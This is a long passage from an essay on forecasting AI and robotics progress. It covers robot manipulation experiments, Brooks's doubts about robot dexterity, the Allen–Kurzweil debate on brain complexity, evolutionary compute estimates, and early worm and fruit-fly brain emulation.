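The robots improved with a modest amount of practice. For T-shirts and shorts, they made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections, and the number they folded per hour rose by half. For boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, and output doubled. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A factory used the boxes they assembled for real packaging. But people still had to judge the attempts, step in when things went wrong and reset the scene for the next try.

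These time limits give the robot more than three minutes to fold a T-shirt and more than eight to fold a shirt, while most people need a minute or less for either. The limits don't show how fast the robots usually were, but most of the failures with the boxes happened because the robots ran out of time. Amin and colleagues describe matching people's speed, robustness and fluency as a major challenge.

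Five months later, Ai and colleagues reported that a single model could match these specialists without separate training for each task. It finished more boxes and more mixed laundry per hour than they did. Its training data included recordings of the specialists' practice, which gave it part of its skill. It also peeled vegetables, sliced a courgette and replaced a bin bag. It made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a shirt inside out and drove through a door in a set of experiments that the company, like Holson, calls a robot Olympics.

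The company also tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, which involved putting things away, using furniture and cleaning up spills. Ai and colleagues report a high success rate, well above that of the company's two previous models. A person could talk the robot through each step of a completely new task, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company could then train the robot on this coaching to do the task alone.

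In the experiment closest to a comparison with people, the model controlled a pair of arms that were longer and much heavier than most in its training data. No robot of that type had been trained to fold laundry. The model folded a T-shirt about as well as expert operators did by remote control on their first attempts. Because the operators used the same grippers, the result shows that the model can match people who are using a robot's hands, but not that it can match people using their own.

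Physical Intelligence chose the tasks and ran all of these tests itself, and it has a commercial interest in good results. Laundry also suits a gripper unusually well. Holson explains that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts without much force at the wrist, with hands that only open and close, and with errors of 1 to 3 centimetres. It can also see whether it is holding the cloth. Making espresso is better evidence of dexterity, because the robot has to press the ground coffee down and lock a metal holder into the machine. It did this without touch sensors, though its joint positions give it some information about force, since an arm that meets resistance stops short of its commanded position.

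The success rates are still low for everyday use. If a robot succeeds nine times out of ten and its failures are independent, it has about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten tasks in a row. At 99 per cent reliability, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

### Brooks's argument about video

Brooks published his essay two months before the first of these papers, and he was arguing against a different approach. Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train their humanoid robots on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up. Brooks thinks robots trained this way will never become dexterous, however much video the companies collect.

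The companies are relying on the earlier success of large networks at recognizing speech, labelling images and producing text. Brooks replies that in all three cases, engineers first put the data into a form that kept the important information. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques engineers had developed to keep speech understandable over the telephone. Image systems keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns across the whole picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models break text into tens of thousands of common words and parts of words. Engineers have no comparable experience with touch, and video doesn't record it.

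Brooks also doubts that the companies are training robots to learn the right thing. Their systems learn which movement to make in response to current sensor readings. He suspects that people often follow a plan when they use their hands, and that touch adjusts how they carry it out. If so, a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Brooks has a commercial interest too. His company makes warehouse robots on wheels, and he writes that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will take over most jobs in two years.

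Several readers challenged Brooks in the comments under the essay. One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He said nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognize several objects by feel and pull out the right one. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors in place of human-like touch, such as ultrasound or pressure sensors. Brooks said he had no objection to that, only to using ordinary cameras alone. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it gives much less reason for pessimism about robots in general.

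A third reader made a better objection, based on language models. Sceptics had long said that a machine could not master language from text alone, because people learn words by connecting them with things, feelings and actions. Language models became fluent anyway, so perhaps robots could become dexterous from video, even though it doesn't capture touch. Brooks admits in the essay that the models' fluency surprised him. But a language model learns from text, which is also what it has to produce, while a robot has to produce forces, which videos don't record. The robot would have to work out those forces by trying things for itself, which is roughly what the practice at Physical Intelligence allows.

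Those experiments show that robots can do more without a sense of touch than Brooks's essay might suggest. They don't refute him, though, because the company used far more than video and its robots had grippers rather than human-like hands. Brooks himself predicts that many future "humanoids" will have grippers, and wheels in place of legs.

Researchers have also begun to collect the data Brooks says is missing. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attaches a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand, and the robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements. Sensors in the robot hand record touch while the wearer handles objects and feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond collecting visual data, though still a long way from capturing everything a person feels.

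### Years, decades or longer

Brooks has become more pessimistic since 2008, when he thought dexterous humanoids were possible by mid-century. In 2025 he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people "any time within decades". He also thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He is also pessimistic about AI in general, and put human-level AI at 2300 in *AGI Has Been Delayed*.

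In five months, Physical Intelligence went from separately trained specialist models to one model that could do the same work and follow instructions in unfamiliar rooms. If others can reproduce this, robots with grippers could be doing a useful range of slow, repetitive jobs within years. A child's general skill with unfamiliar objects is much further off, because it requires better hands, touch sensors and a large amount of data that nobody has collected.

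Self-driving cars give a rough idea of how long a technology can take to go from a good demonstration to everyday use. Brooks recalls that in 1987 he heard Ernst Dickmanns announce a car that had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on a German motorway. More than thirty years later, when Brooks wrote *AGI Has Been Delayed*, every experimental self-driving car on public roads still carried a person to take over in an emergency. By January 2026, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, cars and trucks without drivers were on the road. If robot hands took as long, counting from 2025, they would be in general use in the 2060s. They could take longer, because hands have to do many more kinds of work than cars. They could also arrive sooner, because a robot that drops a shirt does far less harm than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, so companies can put imperfect robots to work much earlier.

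On this evidence, decades is a reasonable estimate for human-level dexterity. An estimate of centuries would require a reason to expect progress to stall. The lack of touch data isn't such a reason, because engineers can build sensors and record more data. The physical work that an intelligence explosion might depend on could also require less than human dexterity. Companies have already redesigned parcels for suction cups, and they could redesign laboratories and factories for grippers.

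Independent tests would make the estimate more reliable. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several shared benchmarks, including RoboArena, which evaluates general-purpose robot policies in the real world. To test Brooks's requirement directly, researchers could give robots and 6-year-olds the same tasks in homes that neither had seen before. People with no stake in the result would choose the objects and count the failures. Some tasks should be impossible by sight, such as finding a key in a full bag.

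Brooks would be wrong about touch if robots passed the test with only cameras and grippers. If they passed only after they had touch sensors and many recordings to learn from, he would be right, and the wait would depend on how quickly engineers could supply both. Moore's doubt would gain the most support if robots had both and, after decades of work, still couldn't light a match as quickly as a person.

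## Paul Allen against Ray Kurzweil on the complexity of the brain

Paul Allen, who cofounded Microsoft and later founded an institute for brain science in Seattle, centred his case on the brain, which Moore had left out of his answer in 2008. In October 2011 Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article in MIT Technology Review called *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a play on the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. Both sides wrote about the year 2045, but their more general disagreement was about how much people have to know about the brain before they can build something equally intelligent.

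### Allen and Greaves's argument

Allen and Greaves (2011) supposed that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming". Their reasoning, as AI Impacts reconstructed it in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), goes roughly like this:

1. A singularity needs new software as well as faster computers, because today's programs would not become more intelligent by running faster.
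2. There are three ways to get that software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. To understand the brain well enough by 2045, neuroscience would have to speed up enormously, and it shows no sign of doing so.
4. To duplicate a brain, people need to know how its parts behave as well as where they are, and that knowledge isn't growing exponentially either.
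5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and it faces the same obstacles as neuroscience.

Kurzweil did not dispute the first step. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he expected $1,000 worth of hardware to match the brain by 2020 but expected the software to take until about 2030.

Allen and Greaves used the example of a bird to explain the trouble with duplicating a brain, and Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also took up the example. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together in the air. In the same way, a perfect scan of a brain would show where every neuron was but not what it did.

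The article ends by predicting that people will still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity is near. This prediction covers the ninety years after 2011 and contradicts Kurzweil and Vinge. But it is compatible with a singularity in 2110, so anyone who cites Allen to argue that the singularity is centuries away needs further evidence.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves call the main obstacle the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialized knowledge to describe it and must keep extending their theories. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Each discovery therefore gives researchers more to explain.

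They also thought that neuroscience advances irregularly. Their examples include long-term potentiation (a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons) and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganize itself). Discoveries like these made researchers revise conclusions they had thought settled, and nobody could have predicted their timing.

Allen and Greaves expect the complexity brake to be temporary, because the brain is finite and the growth in complexity must therefore end one day. But The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* argues that people can truly understand the brain only if the knowledge about it is finite and they have both access to that knowledge and the means to understand it. The essay considers it unlikely that all three conditions will hold. If it is right, people may never fully understand the brain.

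How long the complexity brake would delay a singularity depends on how quickly the work gets harder. The neurologist Steven Novella offered some illustrative numbers a year before Allen's article, in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. He suggested that for some problems each 1 per cent of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If researchers' tools double in power every two years, they become ten times as powerful every 6.6 years, so each 1 per cent of understanding would take 6.6 years and the whole would take about 660. If each 1 per cent is only a tenth harder than the last, the same tools would finish the work in under 30 years, which fits Kurzweil's timetable even though the complexity brake still applies.

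Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and Novella meant his numbers only as symbols. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism of Allen, who argued that progress was slow and that there was far to go. Without comparable measures of the two, a reader can't tell whether neuroscience will get that far by a particular date.

Novella's own examples suggest that how much the complexity brake slows progress also depends on the method. Sequencing the human genome kept getting faster because the last tenth was no harder than the first. In speech recognition, by contrast, more work was producing smaller gains in accuracy when he wrote in 2010. Large neural networks later brought further progress, so at least part of the difficulty came from the older methods rather than from speech itself.

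Christof Koch, who had become chief scientist of Allen's institute, tried to quantify the complexity brake in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012). Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains the calculation. Koch used the number of ways to divide a set of components into groups, which mathematicians call a Bell number. Three components can be divided in five ways: all separate, all together, or any one of the three apart from the other two. Ten components can be divided in 115,975 ways. A single connection between neurons contains about 1,000 kinds of protein on the sending side alone, and the visual cortex in Koch's example has 2 million neurons. He estimated that working through all the possible interactions among those neurons would take about 10 million years, even if the speed of the work kept rising in line with Moore's law.

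The figure is so large because it assumes that researchers must examine every possible grouping. By that standard nobody could understand a microprocessor, yet engineers design them. Koch's own solution was modularity. If ten components form two modules of five, each module has 52 groupings and the pair of modules has two, which makes 106 cases instead of 115,975. Engineers arrange circuits in modules for this reason. The brain probably has modules too, but nobody has a full list of them, and their boundaries may shift over time. Koch's calculation is therefore a good argument against studying the brain by examining every grouping, but it doesn't estimate how much work a better method would take.

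The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied a similar idea to machines that design other machines. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, so an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure is √2 divided by 2, which is correct only if a designer with an intelligence of 1 can produce nothing more intelligent than itself. Yet in Naam's example, a team with an intelligence of 1 built an AI with an intelligence of 2. If that is possible, the same rule gives later successors intelligences of about 2.8, 3.4 and so on towards a limit of 4, so an explosion would start and then level off. This supports Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth rather than Allen's doubts about the date.

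### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. He then defended his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technology improves exponentially. He had earlier used this law to forecast that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

Allen and Greaves had objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil answered, in a passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints, that the laws of thermodynamics also arise from individually unpredictable events. A single gas particle moves at random, but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly. He argued that individual computing projects are similarly unpredictable, while the overall price and capacity of computers follow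 a smooth path. He added that when one technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did, the pressure to find another grows.

The analogy works better for computers than for brains. Thousands of small improvements contribute to progress in computing, which can be measured in units such as calculations per dollar. Understanding of the brain has no such unit, and if it depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, that is too few for the irregularities to average out.

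Kurzweil's first reply about the brain itself is that its structure is highly repetitive. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms. If they were all alike and together contained the brain's 100 trillion connections, each would have about 100,000, and a description of one would largely apply to the rest.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to copy a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. Researchers would learn how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, and then derive methods that AI could use. They could replace a cluster of neurons with a very different program that did the same job. In *One Half an Argument* he says that this often saves a lot of computation, and credits Carver Mead, Moore's partner in the 2005 conversation, and the engineer Lloyd Watts with showing it.

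Finally, Kurzweil remarked that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does the same things. This is his most damaging reply to Allen, because if AI can advance without brain science, a brake on brain science need not slow AI down. Kurzweil made little of the point because he expected brain research to speed AI up.

### The genome calculation

Kurzweil also argues that the brain's design is simpler than it looks, because it must be in the genome and the genome is small. Human DNA has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to record, for a total of 6.4 billion bits, or 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition. One sequence, ALU, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil estimates that lossless compression would reduce the total to about 50 million bytes, and he assigns half of that to the brain. His earlier figure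 in *One Half an Argument* was 23 million bytes of useful information, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word.

A fully developed brain contains far more information than the genome. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, a record of the wiring would take 100 trillion bytes, two million times the size of the compressed genome. One byte is too little, because identifying which of some 86 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. The ratio is therefore closer to ten million.

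Kurzweil concludes that the genome cannot contain a separate instruction for each connection in the brain. Instead, it specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organize themselves as the person encounters the world. Similarly, a few lines of code can print a billion digits of π, and those lines completely describe the output.

If the calculation is right, it limits how much of the brain's design can be inherited, because everything a newborn gets from evolution, rather than from chance or surroundings, has to fit into the genome and the cell that reads it. So the variation among neurons that Allen emphasizes doesn't show that engineers must discover 100 trillion separate facts before they can build an intelligent machine.

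Kurzweil's figure doesn't include what a person learns, as he says himself. It also leaves out the machinery that turns DNA into a body. A message can be short because the reader already has most of the information. For example, "track 7" is enough to produce a symphony for someone who owns the disc. A genome likewise does nothing without an egg cell and the laws of chemistry. Including them may add little to the length of the description, since the genome encodes the cell's own proteins, but it greatly increases the computation needed to grow a brain inside a computer, because all that chemistry would have to be simulated.

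### The objections of Myers and Novella

The biologist P. Z. Myers had attacked the calculation in 2010, after press reports of a talk by Kurzweil. According to these reports, Kurzweil converted the brain's 25 million bytes into a million lines of code and expected engineers to simulate the brain within a decade. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough.

Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is the data, while the program is the development of the whole organism, in which several hundred billion cells affect one another. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he thought Kurzweil's method would compress to about 12 bytes. Nobody could work out its function from those bytes. Biologists had to find out by experiment that it activates a group of other proteins, which control protein production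 and growth. Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its function. He was right, although DeepMind's AlphaFold program has since made great progress on the related problem of how proteins fold.

Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome. He had meant only that the brain's design was less complex than it seemed to people who expected trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". He added that the cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

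This answers the RHEB example, which counts only against the idea that a brain's design can be read from its DNA. But in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers objected to the narrower claim too. He argued that if later events add information to a process, the amount it started with doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Similarly, you can't work out how much information is in Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel processor.

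Whether he is right depends on where the added information comes from. Programmers wrote Word separately and loaded it onto the machine. The counterpart of Word in a person is what they learn, which Kurzweil had set aside, arguing that AI systems can learn too. Interactions among cells, however intricate, add no information if they follow from the starting conditions, just as printing more digits of π adds none to the program that computes them. Chance does add information, but intelligence can't depend on its exact outcomes, since identical twins have slightly different wiring and both learn to talk.

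Novella made the better objection that no brain exists prior to its environment. The visual cortex develops properly only if it receives visual stimulation, and seeing in depth requires using both eyes. The motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. What Kurzweil calls the design is therefore partly instructions for using outside information. But much of this information is very general. A child can learn to see in almost any lit place and learn to speak by hearing almost any language. A machine might get similar input from cameras and recordings. Novella's objection shows that a copy of the inherited design would need something like a childhood, but it doesn't show that the design is large.

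Both critics also denied that the brain's modules simply repeat. Novella noted that each copy has its own pattern of connections to other regions. The primary visual cortex is fairly regular, with a grid of neurons that corresponds to the field of view, and researchers have made the most progress there. The regions for abstract thought and planning have no such map, and nobody knows how a pattern of connections comes to represent a word. Myers compared the pyramidal neurons of the cortex to snowflakes, which share a plan but are all different. He added that the genome doesn't specify the differences between these neurons.

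Kurzweil could agree with that last remark, since his own argument starts from it. If the differences aren't in the genome, they come from chance and experience, and a machine that learns could develop its own. The differences matter far more to someone who wants to copy a particular person, because each one may hold part of what that person knows.

Myers's most effective criticism was that Kurzweil had given no baseline for his exponential growth: no measure of how much people know about the brain now, how much they need to know, or how quickly they are learning it. A penny in the bank also grows exponentially, he wrote, but it will not be a million dollars in twenty years. To reach that, it would have to double about every nine months. The genome calculation doesn't provide the missing measures, because it estimates the size of the brain's design, not how much researchers still have to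 learn. Allen also leaves out a needed number, since he doesn't say how much his "complexity brake" slows researchers down.

### Evolution as a measure of difficulty

A short design can be very hard to find. A 32-byte encryption key fits on a single line, but no computer could find it by trying every possibility. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, and the number of possible strings of that length has about 60 million digits. Neither engineers nor evolution could search them all, but evolution still found a design that works. Some researchers have used the effort that took to estimate how hard finding such a design is.

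Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012), pointed out a flaw in the argument, made by Chalmers and others, that engineers should be able to do what blind evolution has done. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, and they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it did so on only one planet in a trillion. If they concluded from this that intelligence evolves easily, they would be making a mistake similar to that of a lottery winner who met only other winners and concluded that winning was easy.

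Other animals help to correct for this. In slides on the same subject, Shulman considers octopuses, crows and elephants, whose intelligence evolved along separate lines from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. All three lines are unlikely to have been lucky, so intelligence at their level was probably not very hard to evolve once that ancestor existed. But the step from that level to human intelligence happened only once and could still be hard. The ancestor's nervous system might also have been unusually easy to extend, in which case human intelligence would still have depended on luck. How much weight to give these possibilities depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence, and Shulman compares several.

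Repeating evolution's work on a computer would take an enormous amount of computing power. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that it would take more than a century of Moore's law to reach that amount. The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a detailed estimate in a 2020 report on forecasting AI with biological comparisons, and Sempere (2022) quotes the calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

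Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over the whole period had a nervous system about as powerful as a nematode worm's, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10^25 operations per second. For comparison, 7 billion people at 10^15 operations per second each would together perform about 7 × 10^24, slightly fewer. Nervous systems have existed for about a billion years, which is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but she rounded it to 10^16 because a factor of three hardly matters at this scale. This gives a total of 10^41 operations.

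Google trained PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, according to CeSIA's account of Cotra's method. Evolution used some 40 quadrillion times as many. Closing that gap would take 55 doublings, or 110 years at one doubling every two years. That would put the date at about 2132, a generation after the end of Allen's century.

Cotra treated this as an upper limit and gave it a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, so it favours intelligence only where intelligence helps with those. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and keep every improvement. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra's figure also assumes the methods of 2020. Better methods would need less computation. Developers can also close the gap faster than Moore's law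 alone would allow by spending more on each model, while funding lasts.

Sempere objects that Cotra counted the animals' nervous systems but not their surroundings, which a programmer would have to simulate too. A reader replied under his essay that the animals might need only very simple surroundings, like those of a basic computer game. Cotra's figures allow about 10,000 operations per second for each worm. Simulating its surroundings would only double the total if they took the same amount again, but would require about twenty more years of Moore's law if they took a thousand times as much. The lottery problem is more serious, because if human intelligence was a lucky accident, a second run of the same length would probably fail. Moore himself also expected the doublings to stop long before there had been 55 more.

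A single human life is at the other end of the scale. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists this among Cotra's comparisons, as the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10^15 operations per second, that is about 10^24 operations. PaLM's training used more than twice as many, and PaLM was not a human-level AI. Unlike PaLM, however, a newborn brain starts with the results of evolution built in.

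The two comparisons are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so they are little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. But even the one that requires more computation implies a wait of roughly one century if hardware keeps improving. A second century of doublings would make about 10^15 times more computation available, and nobody in this debate has offered a reason to expect the task to be that much harder.

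### Which of Allen's routes remain open

Allen and Greaves are most convincing when they argue that a complete scientific understanding of the brain is far off. Kurzweil did not show that it was near, and the genome calculation doesn't help him, because the brain's principles could be compact and still take a very long time to discover. The work could quite possibly last beyond 2100. But people building an intelligent machine may not need a complete understanding. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that they could use the brain's methods without explaining every detail of how its cells carry them out.

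Their case against duplication is weaker. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. He is right that copying a brain doesn't require a theory of thought. But the bird example still applies to the brain's parts, because a simulation needs rules for how each neuron responds to signals. Even a detailed wiring diagram of a small motion-detecting circuit in the fruit fly, published in 2017, did not settle which of two models of the circuit was correct. Duplication therefore depends on how many kinds of part the brain has and whether researchers can measure how each kind behaves. Allen's article leaves both questions to experiment.

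The argument is weakest against the possibility of building an equivalent of the brain from scratch. Allen and Greaves list this as an alternative to understanding the brain, but later write that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". If that were true, building from scratch would not be an alternative. Evolution is a counterexample, because it produced human intelligence without any such understanding, though it took enormous resources.

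Birds are a counterexample too. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists ways flying machines differ from birds, such as having propellers and fixed rather than flapping wings. These differences are good evidence that nobody copied a bird, but they didn't stop aircraft from flying. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb compares nervous systems with artificial neural networks and says they "aren't wired up like that at all". This is evidence that such networks aren't copies of the brain, but not that they can't match what it does.

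Allen and Greaves's only remaining argument against this route is that AI research was far from its goal in 2011 and was not improving exponentially. That was a fair description of the field at the time, but the complexity of the brain was no reason to expect it to stay true.

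## Attempts to copy a nervous system, from worm to human

Allen argued that nobody could duplicate a brain without knowing both where its parts are and how they behave. Researchers have tried to copy the nervous systems of animals with far fewer neurons than people, starting with a worm. They published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built a model that does everything the worm does. The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a model of it made many correct predictions in 2024, the year researchers published its complete wiring.

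Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) survey this work broadly in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They distinguish between a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original, and an emulation, which has to produce those outputs through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there was none. Their stated aims include attracting people to the field, which is a reason to read their hopes with some caution, but they also list in detail what the field can't yet do.

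### What neuroscientists called unknown in 2008

John Horgan's article in IEEE Spectrum's special report *The Singularity* includes an estimate of the hardware needed to match a brain. If a brain has a quadrillion synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to each other), and each handles ten electrical pulses a second, the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. Supercomputers were expected to pass that figure within a decade, and Japan's K computer later did, reaching 11.3 quadrillion.

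Neuroscientists didn't understand the brain's software, the code by which its pulses carry information. Suppose two neurons each fire ten times in a second, one at even intervals and the other in two bursts of five. They are sending the same message if only the rate matters, but may be sending different ones if the timing matters too. The biophysicist William Bialek calculated that a code based on timing would bring the brain close to the theoretical maximum for carrying information. Wolf Singer, of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, thought that large groups of neurons firing in step might be important, but that the brain probably uses many codes. Koch suspected that there might be no universal principle. Andrew Schwartz, who had trained monkeys to move robotic arms through chips in their brains, told Horgan that no one had any idea how the brain encodes memories.

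As Cannon argued against Allen, not knowing the code is a serious obstacle to reading or editing a mind, but less of one to copying it. If every neuron in a model fired when its counterpart in the brain did, the model would preserve the code without anyone having to decipher it. The builders would still need to know how accurate the copy had to be. For example, if the code depends on timing, a model that reproduces only average firing rates will lose information.

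Steven Rose's objection in the same article is more damaging to the idea of copying a brain. He suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below single neurons and synapses, through genetic, hormonal and other processes. In that case, its total computing power might be many orders of magnitude greater than the enthusiasts' figure, and a model made only of neurons and synapses would leave out some of the brain's computation.

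The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb took a similar view in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015). He wrote that a single neuron handles information in a vastly more complex way than a transistor does, and that neuroscientists keep discovering more that a copy would have to include. He compared this to astronomy, in which the known universe grew faster than rockets improved. But discovering other galaxies didn't make the Moon harder to reach, and people reached it. New details about neurons likewise make a copy harder only if the copy needs them. Researchers can test which details it needs, most easily in small animals.

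### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons by the usual count. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues spent about fifteen years mapping its connectome. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one picture to the next. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons on paper with coloured pens. The map, which combined several worms, shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one neuron to another.

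In 2011 a group of volunteers and scientists started OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole worm, from its ion channels (the pores that let electric charge through a neuron's membrane) up to its behaviour. Few of the worm's ion channels had been measured, so the modellers borrowed many values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go only from the nervous system to the body, so it can't respond to what its body encounters.

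BAAIWorm, which a different group published in 2024, closes that loop. Its simulated neurons drive 96 simulated muscles, the body moves through a simulated fluid, and what the worm senses there affects the neurons. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. But the model has only 136 neurons, fewer than half the worm's total, and its builders checked just five of them against electrical recordings from single cells. They adjusted the strengths of the connections until the whole network's activity resembled that of real worms. The model doesn't yet cover the worm's other behaviour, such as learning to avoid a smell it associates with harm.

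Also in 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict neural activity without using the wiring. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Accuracy improved steadily with more data, and the researchers estimated from this trend that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Progress on the worm has been slow partly because the wiring was for decades the only complete data available. Researchers did not use optogenetics on the worm until 2005. The technique gives neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light can switch them on or off. Recording is still difficult because the worm's body bends as it moves, and the best experiments capture about half of its neurons at once. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world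 work directly on brain emulation. In 2021 Stephen Larson, who had long led OpenWorm, was still calling for an institute to bring the necessary specialists together. Forty years without a complete model is good evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but weaker evidence of how long a large, well-funded team would need.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome might show that one neuron meets another at ten synapses, but it doesn't show how strongly a signal from the first affects the second, and it may not show whether the signal makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. These effects depend largely on molecules, which electron microscope images reveal little about. Some of this information may still be recoverable from the images. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections in mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope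 and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

Other signals bypass the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can travel between neurons without a synapse and act over seconds to hours. Biologists have identified 461 pairs of a neuropeptide and a receptor that responds to it. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because of communication outside the synapses. This is the best evidence for Rose's suspicion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

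A connectome also records an animal's connections at only one moment, but they form, strengthen and disappear as the animal learns. Even among worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ. This suggests that a model can get many connections wrong and still behave like a worm, which is more encouraging for modelling a typical worm than for copying a particular person.

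Recording the neurons' activity helps to fill the gaps, but it may not be enough on its own. Suppose a signal passes through two connections in a row and comes out 12 times as strong. The first might have multiplied it by 2 and the second by 6, or the first by 3 and the second by 4. Someone who records only the input and the output can't tell which. But an experimenter who activates the middle neuron directly can measure the second connection's effect separately. For this reason, Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to activate the worm's neurons systematically until they had worked out how each one responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

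### The fruit fly

An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. Zheng and colleagues published images of an entire fly brain in 2018, and tracing one neuron through them took a person 11.2 hours on average. At that rate, tracing the whole brain would have taken about 780 years of full-time work. The FlyWire project instead used software to trace the neurons and people to correct its mistakes, which took 33 person-years. The connectome it published in 2024 contains more than 50 million synapses.

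Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, one of the simplest kinds that produces pulses. Its voltage *u* follows the equation

τ d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *RI*

where *u*₀ is the resting voltage, *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and without input it drifts back to rest. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

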